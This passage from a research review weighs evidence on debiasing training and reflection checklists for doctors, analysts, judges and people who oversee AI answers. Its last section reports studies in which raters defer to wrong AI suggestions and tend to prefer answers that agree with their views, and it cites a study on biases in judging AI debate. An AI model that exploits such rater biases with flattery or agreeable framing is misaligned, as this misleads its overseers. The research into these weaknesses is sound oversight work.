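Even this may be too favourable. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in design or reporting could have distorted the result. They also found some evidence that successful trials were more likely to be published. Most of the evidence concerns the tasks that the training targeted, so they leave open whether the training changes decisions outside the classroom.

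The average covers very different kinds of teaching. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post about the review, two members of the team write that educational games worked better than lectures, and that lessons on several biases worked better than lessons on one. They think students need to make decisions, see their own bias and learn immediately where they went wrong. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), a press release on the same review, names overconfidence as one of the easier biases to change. Ghassani Swaryandini's explanation is that people rarely get proper feedback on their judgments and tend to remember the times they were right. The review found representativeness hard to change, although it fell more than any other bias in the experiments by Morewedge and colleagues.

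Feedback may be the most useful thing a training session can offer overseers, who otherwise get little of it. To give it, trainers need a set of AI answers whose quality someone has already established.

### How long the benefit lasts

Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that had measured bias again at least two weeks after an intervention. Eleven of these tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases, and none followed people for longer than 12 weeks. In most, games still reduced bias at the last test. Korteling and colleagues would like follow-ups of at least a year before anyone relies on such training in practice, and they suspect that some unsuccessful studies were never published.

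Some benefits show only after a delay. Clegg and colleagues had some people play a game twice, about ten days apart. For confirmation bias, the second session made no difference on the test immediately afterwards, but eight weeks later people who had played twice were less biased than those who had played once. An employer who tests overseers only on the day of the training could wrongly conclude that repeating it doesn't help. Repetition did not help with every bias, though, and Veinott and colleagues found no benefit from it.

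The advantage of games over videos may also shrink over time. In one experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, two of three games initially outperformed a video on the same biases, but none did after 12 weeks.

Aczel and colleagues tested two kinds of training that didn't involve games. They taught one group the definitions of biases and ways to avoid them, and trained another to spot the same error in different situations. Four weeks later, they found no lasting improvement on any single bias, but the second group had improved slightly on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as trusting small samples too much.

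### A whole semester of practice

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed students for much longer. They compared 113 American students in a critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The class taught five rules. One was not to infer a cause from a correlation alone. The others were:

- to expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean)
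- to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort that one cannot recover
- to consider opportunity costs, the value of the best alternative one gives up
- not to expect independent events, such as coin tosses, to even out

The teaching began with an easy case in which nearly everyone follows the rule. For opportunity costs, this case was about someone who opens one of three envelopes, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the other two. Once students had committed to the rule, they spent the rest of the semester on harder cases from many fields, with problems for different rules mixed together. When they broke a rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

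In the tests, students read some facts and a conclusion, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the facts supported the conclusion. In one question, Moldova passes a law against crime, the crime rate drops by 3 per cent over the next two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. Bishop and colleagues also included two questions with reasonable arguments that broke none of the rules, to see whether the class made students sceptical of everything.

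Sixteen months after the class, 94 students answered a new set of questions. The table shows how much lower trained students' ratings were than other students', among those who took all three tests. A larger gap means less bias on the faulty arguments, but on the sound ones a gap means that trained students were more sceptical without good reason.

| Argument | Before the class | End of the class | 16 months later |
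|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty: cause inferred from correlation | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Faulty: regression to the mean ignored | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Faulty: sunk costs counted | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Faulty: opportunity costs ignored | −0.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Sound: causal conclusion | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sound: recommended action | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

The class made no clear difference to the fifth rule, which most students already followed. The gaps for the other four were still large after 16 months, at about 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations. But the trained students had also become somewhat more sceptical of sound arguments, so part of the apparent gain may come from general doubt.

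Only 28 of the trained students took the last test, and they may have been the ones who remembered the class best. Students had chosen their own classes, each test had only one question per rule, and one of the researchers had taught the critical thinking class. The last test also looked like the earlier ones, so the format may have reminded students of what the teacher wanted. They might not have remembered it when reading a newspaper.

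### From lessons to new problems

Psychologists call applying a lesson to new kinds of problems "transfer," and they have good reason not to assume it happens. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters' good calibration about rain does not extend to general knowledge questions. Philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent in judging similar moral dilemmas as academics without that training. The educational psychologist John Sweller, quoted in EducationHQ, goes further, arguing that people think critically about a subject only because they know a lot about it.

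Research on statistics courses is more encouraging. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett telephoned students at the beginning or end of an introductory course and presented their questions as a survey of opinions about sport, without telling the students that it was connected with the course. One question was why players who do brilliantly in their first season often do worse in their second. Students at the end of the course were more likely to mention chance. Bishop and colleagues put the effects on two such questions at 0.42 and 0.48.

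In 1991 Fong and Nisbett taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples either from sport or from tests of ability. Immediately afterwards, people applied the rule equally well to both topics. After two weeks they did worse on the topic they hadn't practised, though still better than untrained people. This suggests that an overseer's training should include examples of every kind of answer the overseer will judge.

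### An unannounced business case

Of the 12 studies Korteling reviewed, only the one by Sellier and colleagues tested transfer under realistic conditions. A business school in Paris offered its graduate students free training that could improve their "managerial decision-making ability", and nearly all signed up to play *Missing*. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes, with a different teacher, when only some of them had played the game. Nobody told them the game and the case were connected.

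The case imitates the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after seals failed in cold weather. Students run a motor racing team and have to decide whether to race on a cold day. Withdrawing would be expensive, and the story and the possible winnings make racing look attractive. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed, which form no clear pattern by themselves. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

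After Sellier and colleagues had excluded students who might have known the case, 290 remained. Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 trained ones. Trained students were therefore 19 per cent less likely to make the wrong choice:

1 − 58.8 / 72.2 ≈ 0.19

The journal's abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19 per cent, which is consistent with the two percentages, but some copies of the paper print 29 per cent.

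The share of students who raced fell by 13.4 percentage points, so the training changed the decision of roughly one student in seven. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 24 points. Korteling and colleagues give a higher figure, writing that the training transferred for about 19 per cent of the students, which they call a low number.

The benefit did not clearly fade. Students who had trained up to 11 days earlier chose to race in 56.8 per cent of cases, and those who had trained about six or seven weeks earlier did so in 63.2 per cent. This difference could easily be due to chance.

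### Did the timetable make the groups comparable?

The students had picked their own training sessions, so perhaps better decision makers had signed up for earlier dates. The trained students did score higher on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, but they took it after the training, which may itself have raised their scores. The effect remained after adjusting for those scores, university grades and several other differences.

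Sellier and colleagues also compared only the students who played the game shortly before or shortly after the case, because these students should have had more in common.

| Played the game | Students | Trained who raced | Untrained who raced |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 290 | 58.8% | 72.2% |
| Within 3 days of the case | 94 | 48.0% | 72.7% |
| Within 2 days | 75 | 48.0% | 76.0% |
| Within 1 day | 50 | 50.0% | 85.7% |

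If keen students had caused the gap by signing up early, it should have shrunk as the period became shorter, but it grew. This is good evidence against that explanation, although the last row is based on only 50 students.

The students came from three degree programmes, however, and solved the case in their own classes. If one programme had both more trained students and better decision makers, that would produce a difference even if the game had no effect. The published analyses do not adjust for programme. Random assignment of students within each class would have ruled this problem out. The researchers also did not preregister their plan.

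The game may also have made students more cautious without making them better at reading evidence. In the racing case, withdrawing was both the cautious choice and the right one. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but Sellier and colleagues found that this did not account for the effect. That only partly answers the objection, because a person can be confident that the safe choice is best. A second version of the case, in which the graphs favoured racing, would have separated better judgment from caution.

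The students' written reasons are more informative. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average versus 2.07) but not reliably more arguments against it (1.23 versus 1.08). They may have been less eager to argue for the attractive option, whereas "consider the opposite" aims to make people think of more arguments against it. But students handed in their reasons together with their decision, so some may have thought of the reasons only after deciding.

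### National risk analysts

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained more than half of the analysts who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for one European country, along with students on related master's courses. The analysts do something like an overseer's job. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture on biases and a group exercise with the same racing case that Sellier and colleagues had used as a test.

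The 56 analysts and 116 students who completed both questionnaires showed less confirmation bias after the training than before it. The two groups improved by similar amounts, and both improved on general questions as well as questions about national risks. The analysts were less biased than the students before the training, even on general questions, which the researchers had not expected. This counts against the view that good thinking depends only on knowledge of the subject, although the analysts may have been better thinkers before they became analysts.

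The training left much of the bias in place. Even at their best, analysts gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions, and students to about 45 per cent. The study again had no untrained group, and people took the second test straight after the training, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The study shows that experienced professionals can improve within an hour, but not whether they later judged national risks any better.

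### The dispute over confirmation bias

The blog post about the 2025 review calls confirmation bias "almost impossible to budge through education". The results from the game experiments, the business case and the risk analysts all suggest that training can reduce it.

The method of teaching probably explains part of the disagreement. In three of the studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, a game reduced confirmation bias but a training video did not. The video that Morewedge and colleagues used had only a small effect. A review that combines many studies of lectures with a few studies of games could easily find little change on average.

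The games may also teach people how to answer the test. Morewedge and colleagues examined this using a measure of confirmation bias with six kinds of problem, only three of which the game taught.

| Kinds of problem | Effect at once (d) | Effect after 8 weeks (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Taught in the game | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Not taught in the game | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Players improved as much on untaught kinds of problem as on the kinds they had practised, and there is no sign that the benefit faded faster. This suggests that they did more than memorise how to solve the practice problems. The division between taught and untaught problems is less certain than it seems, because Morewedge and colleagues list a 1968 test by Peter Wason among the untaught kinds, whereas Sellier and colleagues describe the same game as teaching Wason's card problem from that year. The racing case is better evidence of transfer,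 because it doesn't resemble any of the exercises.

Korteling and colleagues also object that players may have learned only one trick, looking for evidence that would disprove a hypothesis. This would help with unfamiliar problems too, provided they ask people to test a hypothesis. But confirmation bias also affects how people interpret and remember evidence, especially when they care about the conclusion. Few people care whether honey improves a cake, but a supporter of the death penalty cares when a study challenges that view. Neither the racing case nor the questions for the risk analysts tested people in that position.

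The most likely way to reconcile the findings seems to be that people can learn to choose better tests, though there is much weaker evidence that they learn to weigh unwelcome results fairly. Such training could teach a reviewer who believes a program works to try the inputs most likely to break it. It may do less for an overseer whose dislike of an answer's political implications makes its sources seem unconvincing.

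Morewedge and Scopelliti worked on the experiments with *Missing*, the business case and the study of risk analysts. Other teams have found that other games reduce confirmation bias, and independent analysts checked the data from the 2015 experiments. But nobody outside the group has repeated the test of transfer.

### Using a lesson without a reminder

Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, doubted that the usual way of teaching debiasing in critical thinking courses works. People may learn a strategy and agree with it, but they seldom use it unprompted, because they would have to suspect themselves of bias when their judgment seems sound. Kenyon and Beaulac therefore wanted courses to pay more attention to the surroundings in which people reason, and to teach students how to arrange them so that errors are less likely.

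The study of risk analysts supports pessimism about people's ability to notice their own bias. Analysts and students rated themselves as less biased than the average person both before and after the training, and their ratings were unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed. An overseer who waits until they feel biased will probably not use the strategy when they need it.

Sellier and colleagues present their business case as an answer to this kind of objection. Nothing in the case reminded students of the game, yet training still changed some of their decisions. The telephone survey about sport is further evidence that people sometimes use a lesson unprompted, so the strongest version of the objection is wrong.

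A weaker version of the claim still holds. Almost six in ten trained students still chose to race, even though conditions were favourable. They had one difficult problem to solve, in a class where they expected to have to think, and they had taken a course advertised as improving managers' decisions. An overseer who approves two hundred answers a day has much less reason to stop and ask whether a lesson from training applies.

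Training can include practice in noticing when a rule applies. The critical thinking class did this by mixing problems from different fields. A trainer of overseers could mix old AI answers that tend to trigger a particular bias with answers that do not, and reveal the correct verdict after each judgment. Trainees could also watch other people make decisions, which Heerma van Voss and colleagues list among the methods that have reduced bias.

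An employer could also teach overseers what a serious counterargument looks like and keep a reminder on the form to give one each time. None of these trials compared trained and untrained people who both had such a reminder, so it is unknown how much the training would add.

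## What happened when professionals used reflection checklists

People using a checklist don't have to remember a lesson, because they read the steps while they are judging. Researchers have tested written reflection steps on doctors, intelligence analysts, judges and social workers, and these experiments are the closest precedents for a protocol that overseers must complete. The results in medicine are mixed, and in the other professions the steps improved decisions in few experiments.

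### General bias checklists in medicine

With some medical checklists, doctors answer the same questions about their own thinking for every patient. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* describes one by Graber and colleagues that starts with ten questions for recognising when the risk of error is high. One of these is whether there is a diagnosis the doctor must not miss.

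Tung and Melchiorre (2022), in *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 17 studies, six of which used checklists. In one, Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students a general bias checklist, which did not improve their diagnoses. The researchers suggested that beginners don't yet rely much on mental shortcuts, so there may have been little bias to correct. Sibbald and colleagues found that the same checklist didn't help novices or experts read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). A checklist written for electrocardiograms had worked in earlier studies but didn't help in this one, perhaps because the cases were easy.

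DiNardo and colleagues offered a checklist to residents, qualified doctors still training in a specialty. The residents liked it but seldom used it. An employer can require overseers to fill in a checklist, but overseers saying they like it is poor evidence that they will use it to think.

Only 13 of the 17 studies measured whether diagnoses became more accurate. Eight of them found an improvement and five did not. Of the other four, two tested what people knew about diagnostic errors, one examined how they gathered information, and one had no outcome measure.

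Tung and Melchiorre also give success rates for each type of intervention. Teaching people about biases appears to do best, with 6 successes in 8 studies, compared with 4 in 6 for checklists and 4 in 7 for lessons in debiasing strategies. But these 14 successes can't all be improvements in accuracy. Only eight studies improved accuracy, and only four of the 17 combined two types of intervention, so there could be at most 12 such successes. Teaching about biases may therefore appear to do best because of studies that didn't measure accuracy.

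The review, which had not been peer reviewed, found no study that tested diagnosis in real clinical practice. Only 30 of the 1,530 participants were attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients.

### Listing the findings for and against each diagnosis

Silvia Mamede and colleagues developed a more specific procedure, which they call deliberate reflection. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes these steps:

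1. Read the case and give an initial diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings you would expect with this diagnosis but that are absent.
5. Think of alternative diagnoses, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each.

Suppose a doctor thinks that a breathless patient has pneumonia. The patient has a cough, which supports this, but lacks the expected fever and has a swollen calf. Looking for reasons against pneumonia might be enough for the doctor to notice the missing fever. The calf becomes important only when the doctor checks a second diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung, against the same findings. A clot would explain both the breathlessness and the swollen calf, while pneumonia would not explain the calf.

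*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two reviews that found deliberate reflection among the most consistently successful ways to improve diagnostic accuracy. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) report in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* that the improvements occurred in internal medicine and general practice.

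*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two of Mamede's experiments. In one, conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. In the other, reflection helped residents overcome availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, for instance after a recent similar case. The review notes that the residents in the first experiment may have benefited simply from having more time. A trial could test this by giving the control group the same amount of time without the reflection steps.

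The same review describes doctors who used a guided reflection tool to examine why patients had returned to hospital. The doctors then changed how they planned discharges, and fewer patients returned within 30 days. This is encouraging, but the doctors were learning from known outcomes rather than diagnosing new patients, and readmissions can fall for other reasons.

Other experiments found no benefit. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had 186 students diagnose fictional cases. Some relied on first impressions, while others completed a short or long guided reflection, in which they thought of alternative diagnoses and looked for evidence for and against them. Neither version made the final diagnoses more accurate. Lambe had also led one of the two favourable reviews, so bias against the method is unlikely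 to explain the result.

A plausible explanation is that the students didn't know enough to think of the right alternative. In an experiment reported in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, some participants had to write down alternative diagnoses, and others also received a list of possible diagnoses, which might or might not include the correct one. Asking for alternatives did not improve accuracy, but providing a list that contained the correct diagnosis did. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, accuracy tended to be lower than in the control group, though this difference could have been due to chance. Both kinds of list made diagnosis slower.

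For an overseer, the equivalent would be a list of faults that earlier audits found in similar answers. The list could help them catch faults they would otherwise miss, but it might also distract them from new kinds of faults.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have gone furthest in prescribing reflection to professionals. Richards Heuer of the American Central Intelligence Agency devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, and official handbooks in the United States and Britain recommend it. The analyst completes these steps:

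1. List all the possible hypotheses, only one of which can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis.
4. Revise the matrix, removing evidence that doesn't help to distinguish the hypotheses.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
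6. Check whether a different reading of a few important items would change the conclusion.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. List future observations that would support or contradict it.

In the following invented example, an investigator wants to know whether an employee or an outside hacker leaked a document. Ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

| Evidence | Employee | Hacker |
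|---|---|---|
| The employee copied the document the night before | +2 | 0 |
| The employee had threatened to leak it | +2 | 0 |
| The network logs show no intrusion | +1 | −1 |
| The employee passed a lie detector test | −2 | 0 |
| Total of inconsistent ratings | −2 | −1 |

ACH ranks the hacker as more likely, although most of the evidence points to the employee. It ignores supporting evidence, which in this case means discarding the most informative items, though doing so makes some sense when the evidence would fit every hypothesis. A single inconsistent item seldom rules out a hypothesis, because evidence such as a lie detector result can be wrong.

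The word "consistent" is also ambiguous. An analyst may take it to mean how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, or how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. These two probabilities can differ greatly. For example, nearly every spy owns a phone, but someone who owns a phone is very unlikely to be a spy.

### Fifty analysts and a captured stranger

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, were trained in ACH for half a day and told to use it. The others could use any method, but had to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and explain why they rejected the alternatives.

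The task was to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. Analysts read how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe and which of those characteristics the man had. The correct answer was Conda, with a probability of 46 per cent, followed by Dengo (31), Bango (15) and Acanda (8).

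The evidence raises the probability of the Acanda tribe from 5 to 8 per cent, a factor of 1.6, and that of the Conda tribe from 30 to 46 per cent, a factor of about 1.5. It therefore fits both tribes about equally well, and Conda is the better answer only because there are six times as many Conda as Acanda. ACH has no step for considering such base rates.

The table gives the number of analysts in each group. Some of the control group's totals are smaller because the analysts' notes did not always show how they had reasoned.

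| What analysts did | ACH | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how well evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Applied their own scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scores | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
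| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) made analysts more thorough, but they were also less consistent and more likely to ignore the base rates. Neither the analysts who used ACH nor those who didn't did well, given that guessing would have identified the right tribe a quarter of the time. The study had so few analysts that the true effect of ACH on accuracy could be anywhere from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 25.

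There was also little confirmation bias to reduce. Only 1 of the 25 ACH analysts and 4 of 20 in the control group relied solely on supporting evidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of the trained analysts counted supporting evidence despite their instructions. This was arguably sensible, but it means the experiment tested ACH as people use it, not as Heuer designed it. Dhami and colleagues mention that American army intelligence officers also resisted the technique after training and repeated instructions. Even the British Ministry of Defence departs from Heuer's design in its handbook, where it tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores.

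The same 50 analysts also rated how useful each piece of evidence was. The ACH group's ratings agreed much better with a statistical measure of usefulness (an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.17 in the control group). But the probabilities each analyst gave for the four tribes, which should have added up to 100 per cent, added up to an average of 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the control group. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe the ACH group's probabilities as less coherent and marginally less accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent helped more than the reflection steps did, reducing the average error across both groups by 35 per cent.

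### Would ACH do better on a realistic problem?

Defenders of ACH can object that real intelligence rarely comes as exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that doesn't help with a simple problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. But a matrix might be most useful when there is too much evidence to keep in mind.

Karvetski and Mandel made the evidence more realistic. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was worded with terms such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. Before seeing the cases, participants assigned a number to each term and reliability rating, so the researchers could check whether their later judgments fitted their own reading of the evidence.

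Participants who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses software judged no more coherently than those who used no technique. They also gave weight to uninformative evidence, rating it as more consistent with the hypothesis it mentioned than with the alternative. The experiment did not measure accuracy, and the participants were not analysts.

Karvetski and Mandel summarise two other experiments. In 2019 Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin had people judge probabilities before and after using ACH. The judgments became less coherent and were no more accurate than a control group's. People using ACH also tended to count two pieces of evidence separately even when one always accompanied the other. An overseer could make the same mistake by counting two websites as independent support for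 a claim when one had copied the other.

The more favourable evidence is weak. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Lehner and others, with only 24 participants, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. The experiments give no good reason to expect ACH to make experts more accurate, though they are too few and too artificial to rule this out.

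### Judges and social workers

Zenker and colleagues' Swedish experiment on a witness's criminal record involved 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges. Some had to write reasons why the witness's conviction for weapons offences would affect his credibility and reasons why it would not. All the judges then chose one of four answers, ranging from no effect to a strong effect.

Among professional judges, 79 per cent of those who wrote reasons said the conviction had no effect, compared with 76 per cent of those who did not. None of the 96 who wrote reasons thought it clearly or strongly damaging, compared with 7 of the other 143. Among lay judges, 61 per cent of those who wrote reasons saw no effect, compared with 63 per cent of those who did not. Zenker and colleagues found weak evidence that writing reasons helped professional judges and no evidence that it helped lay judges.

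The instruction may not have caused even the small difference among professionals. The judges answered by post, and fewer returned the longer form, which asked for reasons on both sides. The researchers also excluded people who had left the reasons blank, so those who remained may have been more careful from the start. Another reason for doubt is that writing one reason on each side did little for people's calibration in *Reasons for Confidence*.

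In *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making*, Featherston, Shlonsky and colleagues (2019) found only four relevant studies, three on mental health diagnoses and one on returning children to their families. The one trial of "consider the opposite" found no effect on decisions. An online course and a nomogram (a chart for working out a probability from several pieces of information) did reduce errors. A nomogram shows how far the evidence should move the judgment, whereas a request for counterarguments leaves this open. Each method was tested in only one study, so the comparison is only suggestive.

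### Structured prompts or awareness training

Merla, Gabbert and Scott (2025), in *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, reviewed 38 studies from law, medicine, education and the workplace. They covered only implicit bias, the unintended influence of characteristics such as race, gender or age. They excluded anchoring and confirmation bias, so their results apply to those errors only by analogy.

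The review separates changes to the decision process from attempts to change the person deciding. In the review, an effect counts as strong if the intervention clearly reduced bias across the whole sample.

| Approach | Studies with a strong effect |
|---|---|
| Changing which information people see, or its layout | 7 of 10 |
| Adding structure, such as a scoring guide | 7 of 8 |
| Prompting people to reflect or correct themselves | 3 of 9 |
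| Changing assumptions about other people | 3 of 5 |
| Changing automatic associations | 1 of 4 |

Changes to the decision process had strong effects in 14 of 18 studies, compared with 7 of 18 for changes to the person deciding. A summary for practitioners from CREST, a British centre for security research, recommends improving the decision process first and adding practical training.

The contrast is less impressive on closer inspection. All seven successes in the first row come from a single article on how employers display job candidates. Without that article, the success rate for process changes falls to 7 of 11. Three of the studies in the second row required longer shortlists, which put more women on them but did not increase the number selected. The review also compares success rates across studies with different tasks, rather than comparing how the same people did when using a prompt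 or attending a course.

Some individual results are still useful for writing a protocol. Teachers gave lower grades to one racial group when they graded on general impressions, but not when they followed a detailed scoring guide. In a hiring experiment, male evaluators stopped favouring one gender when they had to decide, before seeing the applications, how much each criterion mattered. Both methods limit how far people can adjust their standards to suit a first impression.

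Reflection prompts worked best when they gave people a specific task. Teachers who had to pause and plan their response referred fewer Black students for discipline. When an on-screen reminder that age can bias judgment directed evaluators to job-related skills, the gap between older and younger applicants narrowed or disappeared. Mock jurors who received general instructions about implicit bias discussed it more, but the instructions did not reduce differences in verdicts and sometimes caused overcorrection.

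Awareness training can work too, if it includes enough practice. One police course combined lessons about bias with realistic simulations and immediate feedback. Officers treated people better in real encounters, and complaints of discrimination fell over about ten months. The course took around 12 hours and needed simulators and trained instructors. It was one of only two interventions among the 38 with strong effects in real professional work. The other was a standard protocol for managing labour, which reduced caesarean rates among Black patients.

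A direct comparison of a structured method with awareness of bias gave a less favourable result. In 2020 Maegherman and colleagues taught analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to some of 191 law students and gave the rest only information about cognitive bias. Both groups preferred questions that could cast doubt on a suspect's guilt, and their ratings of how likely he was to be guilty did not differ. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the method's matrix.

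### Why some checklists worked

The successful procedures usually directed attention to particular facts. Deliberate reflection requires the doctor to match each diagnosis to the patient's findings, and the car experts had to argue against a particular price. But specific steps are not enough, because ACH also deals with the details of the case. The rule for combining the answers must also be sound, and ACH's rule discards supporting evidence and leaves out base rates.

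People also need the knowledge to carry out the steps. This would explain why deliberation helped residents but not students, and why a list of diagnoses helped only when it contained the right one. Mamede and colleagues later made residents less prone to availability bias by teaching them the features that distinguish diseases with similar symptoms. Examples of a sound citation and a fabricated one may help overseers more than a definition of confirmation bias.

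Several of the failures may be weak evidence about whether the checklists work. The electrocardiograms were easy, most of the Swedish judges gave the conviction no weight even without the instruction, and few of the British analysts ignored contrary evidence. A checklist can't remove a bias that people don't have, so researchers should establish that overseers make an error before testing a checklist against it.

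A test of a checklist also needs a standard for the final judgment. Doctors' answers can be compared with a known diagnosis, but there was no agreed answer for the Swedish judges' decisions. Confirmation bias fell among the national risk analysts after training, but nobody checked whether their risk assessments improved. If the British experiment had measured only how well analysts recognised useful evidence, ACH would have looked like a success.

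## Reflection aids for people and models that judge AI answers

Unlike most of these doctors and analysts, an overseer starts with an answer from the AI system, often accompanied by a fluent argument for it. Researchers have tried to help people and models judge such answers by showing them arguments for both sides, making them answer first, or asking them to re-examine a verdict for bias.

### Biases in people who rate AI answers

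Many people defer to the AI. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. For *AI Knows Best?* (2025), researchers asked tutors and online participants to make tutoring decisions, some of them with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66 per cent of the time and online participants 75.5 per cent. People who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer errors on those items.

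Raters were also slightly more likely to choose longer answers in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), an analysis of people's preferences between pairs of answers. The chosen answers were slightly more positive in tone as well. Neither result proves a bias. A longer answer, for example, may contain more useful information.

The same doubt applies to formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from data used to train AI systems. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time; the equivalent figure for technical jargon was 54.4 per cent.

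To separate style from quality, the researchers then produced pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and had three people judge each pair. People showed no clear preference for flattery, choosing the more flattering version about half the time. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had earlier found, in a large set of human ratings, that raters were more likely to prefer answers that agreed with a user's opinions. The two results may be compatible, because raters can easily spot gushing praise but may not notice when an answer tells them what they already believe.

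People who judge arguments between two AI systems can be swayed in similar ways. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues ran a preregistered study of 369 participants, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), and found that presentation style shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

### Showing people arguments for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether seeing both sides makes people defer less. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few participants would have known the answers.

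Participants first chose an answer and stated how likely it was to be right. They then discussed the question with an AI model, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and gave a final answer and probability. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also read two model-written arguments before the discussion, one for each answer.

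Recchia and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model's answer in log-odds. If p is the probability that someone gives an answer, then:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0. Someone who starts there and moves by 1.07 ends at about 74 per cent, and someone who moves by 1.60 ends at about 83 per cent. This scale is useful because a move from 90 to 99 per cent counts as large. The move is only nine percentage points, but it cuts the person's estimated chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred.

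| | Discussion only | Discussion and both arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Final answers that were right | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The arguments made people defer less, but they did not improve overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. They also significantly worsened the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities. This score has two common versions, one twice as large as the other, so the figures are useful here only for comparing the groups.

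Neither group was more accurate than the model alone, which was right 75 per cent of the time. The group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model, so its members would have done better by always copying its answer. Still, the discussion helped people who knew little about the subjects. Only 55 per cent of all answers were right before it.

In an unplanned analysis of the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than people who had not (p < 0.001).

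### How the results fit together

People could get better at resisting the model's errors without a clear gain in overall accuracy because the model was wrong on only one question in four. A gain of 16 percentage points on those questions would raise overall accuracy by only 4 points. The two groups differed by that amount, and with this many participants the difference could have been due to chance.

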